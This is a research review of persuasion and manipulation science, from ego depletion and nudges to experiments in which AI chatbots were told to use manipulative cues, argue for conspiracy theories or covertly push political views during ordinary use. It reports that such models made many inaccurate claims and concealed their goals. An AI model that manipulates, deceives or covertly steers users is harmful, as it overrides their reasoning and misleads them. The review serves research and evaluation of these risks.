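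The claim that depleted people are easier to influence comes from consumer psychology. In 2009 Bob Fennis, Loes Janssen and Vohs argued that dealing with an initial request uses up self-control and makes people more likely to agree to the next one. Their argument depends on depletion after brief effort, which has not replicated. Manipulation tests for AI do not appear to rely on it. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, count cues in a model's messages, such as false promises or making users doubt their own perception, not features of the user's mental state. Researchers could reasonably ask whether people are easier to persuade after hours of work, but they would have to test people who had worked that long.

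Developers who want to limit the length of annotation sessions can measure the decline directly by placing golden questions at random points in a shift and comparing accuracy by time worked. They should also assign session lengths at random, because annotators who choose to continue may be the ones who tire least. Where no correct answer exists, developers could repeat items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for detecting inconsistency, to see whether judgments become less stable as the shift goes on.

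Replications did not support the ego depletion claim that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken performance on the next task. One multi-lab study gives good support for an after-effect when demanding work lasts at least half an hour, but this is evidence of fatigue rather than of a limited store of self-control. Declining vigilance is a sounder reason than ego depletion to schedule breaks for annotators who monitor for rare problems. The evidence is too thin to say how long sessions should last for annotators who compare answers.

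## Manipulative cues, influence techniques and nudges

Many of the manipulative cues that researchers count in AI messages are techniques from social psychology, and Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence* made several of them famous. Most have replicated in some form, but their effects are usually small and vary widely between uses.

### Social proof, scarcity and staged requests

Social proof is the tendency to follow what other people do. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland in 2023 and found an error rate of 33%.

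Merely telling people what others do has a weaker effect. In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius reported that 44% of hotel guests reused their towels when a card said most guests did, compared with 35% of those who saw a standard environmental message. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter found no such advantage in two German hotels in 2014, but Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues later pooled seven towel experiments and concluded that the effect was real. In much larger trials of about 600,000 American households, Hunt Allcott found that letters comparing a family's energy use with its neighbors' cut consumption by about 2%. Social proof has therefore survived replication, but with a smaller effect. A chatbot's claim that most people agree with it is more like the message on the towel card than like pressure from a room full of actors.

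People want something more when it is scarce, either because little of it is left or because time is running out. In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole, people rated cookies as more desirable when the jar held two than when it held ten. There appears to be no multi-lab replication, and the best field evidence is commercial. In 2017 the marketing company Qubit analyzed 6,700 experiments on retail websites and estimated that notices of low stock raised revenue per visitor by 2.9%, messages about other shoppers by 2.3%, and countdown timers by 1.5%. Qubit sold such tools, so it had no reason to understate their effects. The scarcity effect has provisionally survived, but at a smaller size. Some of it may be a sensible response, since a truthful notice that two rooms are left is useful information.

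Someone using the foot-in-the-door technique makes a small request before the real one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported in 1966 that 53% of Californian housewives who had answered a few questions about soap later agreed to let a team of men inspect their household products for two hours, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The finding has provisionally survived, but the effect is smaller than first reported and the evidence is old.

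The door-in-the-face technique follows a request so large that people refuse it with a smaller one. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counseling young offenders, then asked them to take a group to the zoo once. Half agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17% of students who heard only that request. A preregistered replication in Germany by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, reported in 2021, found similar rates of agreement. But the finding has survived only for spoken agreement. A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique made people more likely to say yes but not reliably more likely to follow through.

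The largest published test of AI manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, does not include staged requests in its list of cues. A model could make an extreme demand, then retreat to a moderate one, and still score zero, although this technique is one of the better-replicated ones.

### Fear, guilt and the design of messages

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, gathered 30 meta-analyses of choices such as how frightening, vivid or explicit to make a persuasive message. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants, and each study compared two versions of a message. The median of the meta-analyses' average effects was r = 0.10, or a d of about 0.2.

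For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It is wider than a confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average effect. The prediction interval included zero for 28 of the 30 choices, so the version that does better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

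| Message choice | Average r | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing people briefly, then giving a reason to agree | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Portraying the reader as more vulnerable to a threat | 0.16 | −0.25 to 0.52 |
| Portraying a threat as more severe | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| A stronger fear appeal overall | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |

The first two rows are the exceptions. In a typical study of the confusion technique, a seller gives the price of a pack of cards as "300 pennies" before calling it a bargain. Of the 30 choices, only this technique has a narrow interval well above zero. It plausibly bypasses reason, but the evidence comes from only 14 studies with 1,106 participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken used all effect sizes as published, so some of the averages are probably too high.

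Specifying the circumstances did not make the results much more predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 effects under one condition, such as a particular audience or type of request, and 97% of the prediction intervals still included zero. When they combined two conditions, 99% did. This does not imply that persuasion is weak, because the effects are differences between versions of a message, and two very persuasive versions can be equally persuasive.

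Fear appeals have survived in reduced form. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.29. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded that meta-analysis because some of its comparison groups had read no message. In their own comparison of strong and weak fear appeals, the advantage of strong appeals is unreliable. If true effects follow a bell curve, their interval implies that the stronger appeal would be less persuasive in roughly a third of new studies.

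Researchers disagree about whether guilt appeals work. In 2000 O'Keefe found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 26 studies, Wei Peng and colleagues reported a small positive effect, but their average combined feelings of guilt with attitudes and behavior. A message can make people feel guilty without changing their minds, perhaps because they resent it.

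### Nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or altering their cost. Examples include reminders, simpler forms and preselected options. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, but the evidence on nudges is relevant because it comes from the largest body of experiments on how small changes in presentation affect behavior.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43 and moderate publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) judged the bias severe and estimated a corrected average of 0.04, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.00 and 0.14. The corrected average was 0.00 for nudges that gave people information and 0.01 for nudges that offered help, such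 as reminders. For nudges that changed the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, the estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive.

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread as evidence that nudges don't work. For nudges as a whole, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not, so they aren't evidence for or against an average effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also found that effects varied in every area except finance, so some nudges may work even if the average is near zero.

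Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected average depends on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. With a center of 0.04 and an estimated spread of about 0.3, about 45% of nudges would have to backfire, yet only 9% of the published estimates are negative. Under the model, the gap exists because many negative results went unpublished. The data also fit a different explanation, in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire. Replication Index calculates that the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26 under the same model, but that number has limited practical use because nobody can pick only the successful nudges in advance.

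The average may also combine effects that don't belong together. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08. It came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% larger pasta portions on some days, and people given more pasta ate more. Barbara Rolls, who led the original research, told them the study involved no nudging.

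Government trials avoid most of this dispute because nobody chose which results to report. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the records of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", government teams that apply behavioral science to public services. It compares 126 of these trials with 26 published in academic journals.

| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
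| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Typical group size | 484 | 10,006 |
| Took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos calculated that the typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 percentage points. If the true effect were 1.4 points, such a trial would reach significance mainly by overestimating it. In their final analysis, they attributed about 70% of the gap between academic and government results to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often worked with people face to face, while governments sent letters and emails.

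An increase from 17.2% to 18.6% equals a d of only about 0.05, but a letter that costs almost nothing can still be worth sending. Nudges other than defaults have therefore survived with much smaller effects, though not in every area. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) again found that the apparent effect did not withstand correction for publication bias.

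### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. The government comparison excluded defaults, which should be assessed separately because their effects are much larger. A meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarized by Columbia Business School, found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, though the size of the effect varied considerably between studies.

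A nudge can change what people choose much more than it changes what eventually happens. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrollment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but the gains had shrunk by 36 months and the average increase in savings was modest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) point to several reasons in *Smaller than We Thought?*: workers change jobs, often withdraw their savings when they leave, and opt out of automatic increases.

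Similarly, people are much more likely to be registered as organ donors when registration is automatic, but *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* examined countries that switched to presumed consent between 2000 and 2023 and found only a small, non-significant rise in deceased donors. Donation also depends on hospitals and relatives, which changing the default does not affect.

The effect of defaults has survived replication for immediate choices, and is smaller for long-term outcomes. An AI agent that books a flight or accepts a contract term unless the user objects is setting a default, which may influence the user's decision without any persuasive language. Preselected ratings in annotation software could have a similar effect on annotators. A count of manipulative cues would not include either kind of default.

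### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model used manipulative cues, which they called its propensity, and how much people changed their beliefs or behavior, which they called its efficacy. Their nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or which of two fictitious health supplements they preferred, depending on the experiment. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In two, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. One version of the model was told to use manipulative cues, while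 the other was given only the goal and told not to deceive or invent information. In the control condition, participants turned over cards with arguments for one side.

Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy experiment, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. The groups and investments were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

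A language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an outside group ("othering"), making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions that inform them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses with instructions to manipulate and 8.8% without them. With simulated participants, the rates were more than twice as high, at 64.5% and 22.3%.

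The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs changed, calculated from the published counts. People who started on the opposite side from the model or cards count as switching if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started on the same side or at the midpoint count as strengthening their view if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Topic and outcome | Cards | AI without cue instructions | AI with cue instructions |
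|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy conversations, manipulative cues were more than three times as frequent under instructions to manipulate, but no outcome detectably changed. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The share of people who switched sides differed by about 3 percentage points between the two models, with a margin of error from roughly −3 to +9.

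Across all topics, the two models differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes: the strengthening of views about finance and both belief measures in health. The instructions therefore affected some beliefs, but the researchers did not count cues in the finance and health conversations because they had validated their AI judge only on policy. It is unknown whether cues caused the differences. The model instructed to manipulate was also exempt from the ban on deception, so the two models differed in more than the number of cues.

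Effects on behavior were smaller. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to either model, compared with 34% after reading the cards. In the finance experiment, 60% and 62% invested a bonus, compared with 52%. Donations did not differ significantly between conditions, nor did either measure of behavior in the health experiment.

### What the comparison with cards can establish

The control group matters because many people change their answers without talking to an AI. In the policy experiment, 46% of those who began on the opposite side switched after talking to a model that had no cue instructions, but 31% of those in the control group switched after only reading the cards. The conversation added about 14 percentage points.

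Those cards were themselves persuasive, so the comparison does not measure the AI's total influence. In the health experiment, they carried enthusiastic or critical reviews from supposed users, a form of social proof, and were more effective than the cards on other topics. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the AI's weak results in health, and also suggest that the model's safety training on health made it repetitive.

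The design also can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary conversation, since people may have learned more by asking questions about the funds than by reading six cards. Adding a group that talked to a model that openly discussed both sides would isolate the effect of hidden advocacy, and adding a group that received no information would show how many people change their answers anyway.

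People in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pooled everyone in a country, including those who read the cards. They therefore show that populations differ in how readily people revise their answers or take part in a petition, but not that the AI was more manipulative, or more effective relative to the cards, in one country than in another.

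### Why the cue correlations are not causal

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and doubt about the environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with behavior. The researchers did not randomly assign the cues, and the model's use of them depended partly on what the participant wrote, so these associations don't show that fear appeals reduce belief change or that othering increases it.

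Suppose fear appeals have no effect at all. Half of the participants are stubborn and switch sides 20% of the time, while the other half are open-minded and switch 60% of the time. The model resorts to fear with 80% of the stubborn people and 20% of the open-minded ones. The share who switch after a fear appeal is then

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%,

while the share who switch without one is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%.

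The model appealed to fear with people who were hard to convince, so its success rate was almost 50% lower when it did, even though the appeals had no effect.

The topic can also create a misleading correlation in the other direction. One of the American policies was ending federal funding for public broadcasters. A model arguing for this would naturally question the reliability of the media, which fits the definition of the cue "creating doubt about a person's environment". If people also changed their views more on that policy than on others, the cue would appear persuasive even if any other argument would have worked as well.

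Errors in counting add to the uncertainty. The AI judge matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters 57.3% of the time on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of these harder responses, agreement between the judge and experts was 0.15, not far above chance. To learn whether a cue works, researchers would have to instruct the model to use it with a random half of participants and keep everything else the same.

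### Manipulation that fails

One reply to these results is that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a damaging change in what the person believes or does. In their view, every manipulative attempt causes process harm because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. Someone who tries to frighten a patient into buying a useless supplement has done something wrong even if the patient doesn't buy it.

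This is a good reason to count cues and train models to avoid them, which a developer can do before release without risking real harm to anyone. But it does not justify treating the count as a measure of impact, because a model that uses twice as many cues has made more objectionable attempts but may not have changed more people's minds.

The count is also an incomplete measure of attempts to manipulate. Under the researchers' definition, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, yet both models concealed theirs, so a response with none of the eight cues could still be part of an effort to steer someone without their knowledge. A cue can also be hard to tell from legitimate argument. A warning about a real danger may frighten people, but it counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates the danger, which the judge may be unable to check.

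The measure a developer needs depends on the decision it has to make. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory manipulation threshold to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically, in ways that could cause severe harm. It concerns efficacy, so a low cue rate would not show that a model falls below the threshold. King also cautions that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior elsewhere, so a small laboratory effect would not show this either. Benchmarks such as DarkBench score a model's messages without measuring any effect on people, so they provide evidence of propensity only.

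### Subliminal influence and Article 5

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones "beyond a person's consciousness", but only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

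The popular idea of subliminal persuasion began with a false claim. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, had greatly increased sales. He later conceded there was too little data to mean anything. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial tapes whose hidden messages were supposed to improve memory or self-esteem. The tapes improved neither, even when users believed they had.

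A word shown subliminally can speed up a person's response to a related word, but the effect usually fades within a fraction of a second. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reported that subliminally flashing the name of a drink made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The experiments were small, and there appears to be no multi-lab replication. Subliminal influence did not survive as a general means of persuasion, and its effect on people who already want something is unsettled.

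For chatbots, the ban on other manipulative and deceptive techniques is more important than the ban on subliminal ones, because users can see the words in a chat. Text can hardly be subliminal in the strict sense, though sounds, images and video could be. A cue count is relevant to whether a system uses a prohibited technique, but it provides no evidence on the remaining conditions. Determining whether the technique led people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made requires a control group. Akbulut and colleagues could not test for significant harm because inflicting it on participants would be unethical, so regulators would have to look for it among real users.

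## Persuasion in conversation: size, personalization and durability

A ten-minute conversation with an AI system can move people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Earlier research gave little reason to expect this, because it found that contact from election campaigns hardly ever changes how people vote. The two findings are compatible once one considers timing, topic and how many people would have such a conversation.

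### Campaigns and canvassers

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new ones, mostly on door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Opposing campaigns didn't know which individuals were in the treatment group, so they could not have canceled out an effect by responding.

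Campaign contact many months before an election often changed opinions when researchers measured them immediately, but the change faded before election day, and the same methods usually stopped working as the election approached. Campaigns also had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most can rely on their party.

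In a famous 2014 study in *Science*, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a single short talk with a gay canvasser produced a large increase in support for same-sex marriage that lasted for months. Broockman, Kalla and Peter Aronow then found signs that the survey data had been fabricated. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied this but said the original data had been destroyed, and *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015.

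Broockman and Kalla later tested the idea properly. Canvassers in Miami talked to voters for about ten minutes, asking them to recall a time they were judged for being different and relate it to transgender people's experiences. A second group of voters talked about recycling instead. Three months later, the first group was still more accepting of transgender people than the second. In Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Kalla and Broockman explain that the retraction left the original hypothesis unproven but did not disprove it.

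They reported three further field experiments in 2020. Conversations in which canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories without judgment reduced prejudice for at least four months, though the effect in the first experiment was only d = 0.08. Conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. Conversation can therefore produce lasting change, but the human evidence gave no reason to expect that presenting many facts would do so.

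### Facts persuade better than other strategies

In experiments with AI, facts have worked better than stories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, before rating it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinions shifted by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

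The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, while telling it only to be as persuasive as possible produced 8.3. Imitating the canvassers' method and appealing to people's moral values were both less effective than the instruction simply to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

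These claims were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. This fits the weak link between manipulative cues and belief change in Google DeepMind's study, since a model can persuade by supplying many relevant claims, without using threats or guilt.

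Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Because size is a poor guide, developers have to test whether a new model is more persuasive.

### Voters and conspiracy theories

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters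 by about ten points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of at least ten points. Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts the difference between this result and the presidential one, because the ballot measure had no party label. The theory fits the results from Canada and Poland less well, since voters there were also choosing between parties. None of these results contradicts the finding of zero effect on election day, because Lin and colleagues measured the main effects straight after the conversation.

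In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) confirmed that AI can be more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. They tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

AI can also change beliefs that people hold strongly. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

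The finding that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories has replicated well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a systematic review in which the average reduction across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations. Waldron describes a version in which participants thought they were talking to a human expert and the arguments still worked, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the method to theories about the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations still showed promise, even though these theories were so new that little evidence against them had accumulated.

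The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had participants pick a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory increased belief in it, so the fact that AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories is not evidence that it is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. The researchers corrected every false claim in a second conversation afterwards.

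### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a 2023 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang, which covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and people did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behavior, though AI was worse at changing what participants intended to do. In 2025, Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel combined seven studies of language models, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between the models and people (0.02 standard deviations).

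Those averages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Most of the experiments in the 2023 meta-analysis used older technology, and many comparisons in both involved a single written message. A person with time to write one message can match the length and detail of an AI's, but in a live conversation the AI can write far more in the same time.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, directly compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people they were trying to convince. In three of the four experiments, a person or an AI argued for one of ten UK policies over text. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

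The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them, studied their own results and saw what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

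| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every group, and no individual was clearly better than the AI. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

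The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

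This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is responsible, because the limit changed the messages' length, speed and content together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, but the researchers did not randomly assign it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

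In the fourth experiment, which measured behavior, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

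In text conversations between strangers, the AI's advantage is large and consistent, but these experiments do not show that AI would be more persuasive than the same people face to face. Canvassers usually work in person, where they can use their voice and presence. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so they couldn't reuse prepared text. Everyone talked to a stranger, and a friend or doctor might have been more persuasive.

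### Whether personalization adds anything

Many people worry that AI will be persuasive because it can tailor a message to each individual. The best-known evidence comes from psychological targeting, which matches messages to personality. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that, in Facebook campaigns reaching about 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness attracted up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software chose who saw each advertisement, so the people who saw matched advertisements might have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones.

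Matz and colleagues tested personalization again in 2024, using messages written by ChatGPT. Across experiments with 1,788 participants in total, people generally found messages that matched their psychological profile more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than with a human debater who lacked this information. Without the information, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over people.

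The 81% figure compares a personalized AI with an ordinary human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. Part of it may come from an advantage that GPT-4 has over people regardless of what it knows about them. Isolating personalization requires comparing the same AI with and without personal information.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale. They gave models participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on data about age, gender and politics. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no personalization method added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

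Small experiments can't reliably detect an effect of this size. Suppose people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for their initial opinions. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 0.43² ≈ 34,000 people.

An experiment with a few hundred people per group would usually miss the effect or greatly exaggerate it, so the large early estimates deserve caution.

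The findings also conflict partly because researchers mean different things by personalization. Matching an advertisement's tone to someone's personality and telling a chatbot that person's age are different methods, and both differ from answering the reasons the person gives. An AI in conversation answers those reasons even in the condition researchers call non-personalized. Costello and colleagues' model, for example, tailored its argument to a believer's own evidence without a psychological profile. Knowing more about a person in advance may add little because the conversation already reveals what matters.

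These experiments tested short conversations with strangers, so they can't rule out that personalization has a larger effect in a long relationship. A chatbot that remembers months of private conversations has far more information about its user than a model given a few demographic facts, and the user may also trust it more.

### How much of the change lasts

Opinions drift partway back after a persuasive conversation. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on support for American presidential candidates remained after a month.

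The longest follow-up is in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and any difference in giving between those who had talked to the AI and the others was within the margin of error.

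These figures suggest that opinions change back quickly at first and more slowly later. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% left after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because it combines different experiments and models, and the researchers did not preregister the long follow-up. But an effect that lasts this long is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

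The reduction in conspiracy beliefs seems to last longer, as it had not faded after two months. This may be because the AI refuted specific evidence and few people will hear a new defense of the theory in the following weeks, whereas a political opinion can be challenged whenever the subject comes up. No experiment appears to have tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of belief using the same type of conversation and follow-up.

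### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all the experiments so far, people discussed a topic that researchers chose. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for the topic to arise or raise it without making them suspicious. Velez and colleagues tested how well this works by building their own chatbot service and paying registered voters in three American states to use it.

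After four weeks of normal chatbot use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could raise the subject only briefly and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

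Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Measured as yes-or-no support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are not directly comparable with the shifts of about ten points in earlier experiments, which used a 100-point scale. On the researchers' five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 out of a possible 4, or about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the earlier results. Covert argument moved them by about 1 point out of 100.

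The covert effect may not be above zero. The main result was barely significant in a preregistered one-sided test for movement in the intended direction, and its 95% confidence interval reached zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant effect and no sign of one building.

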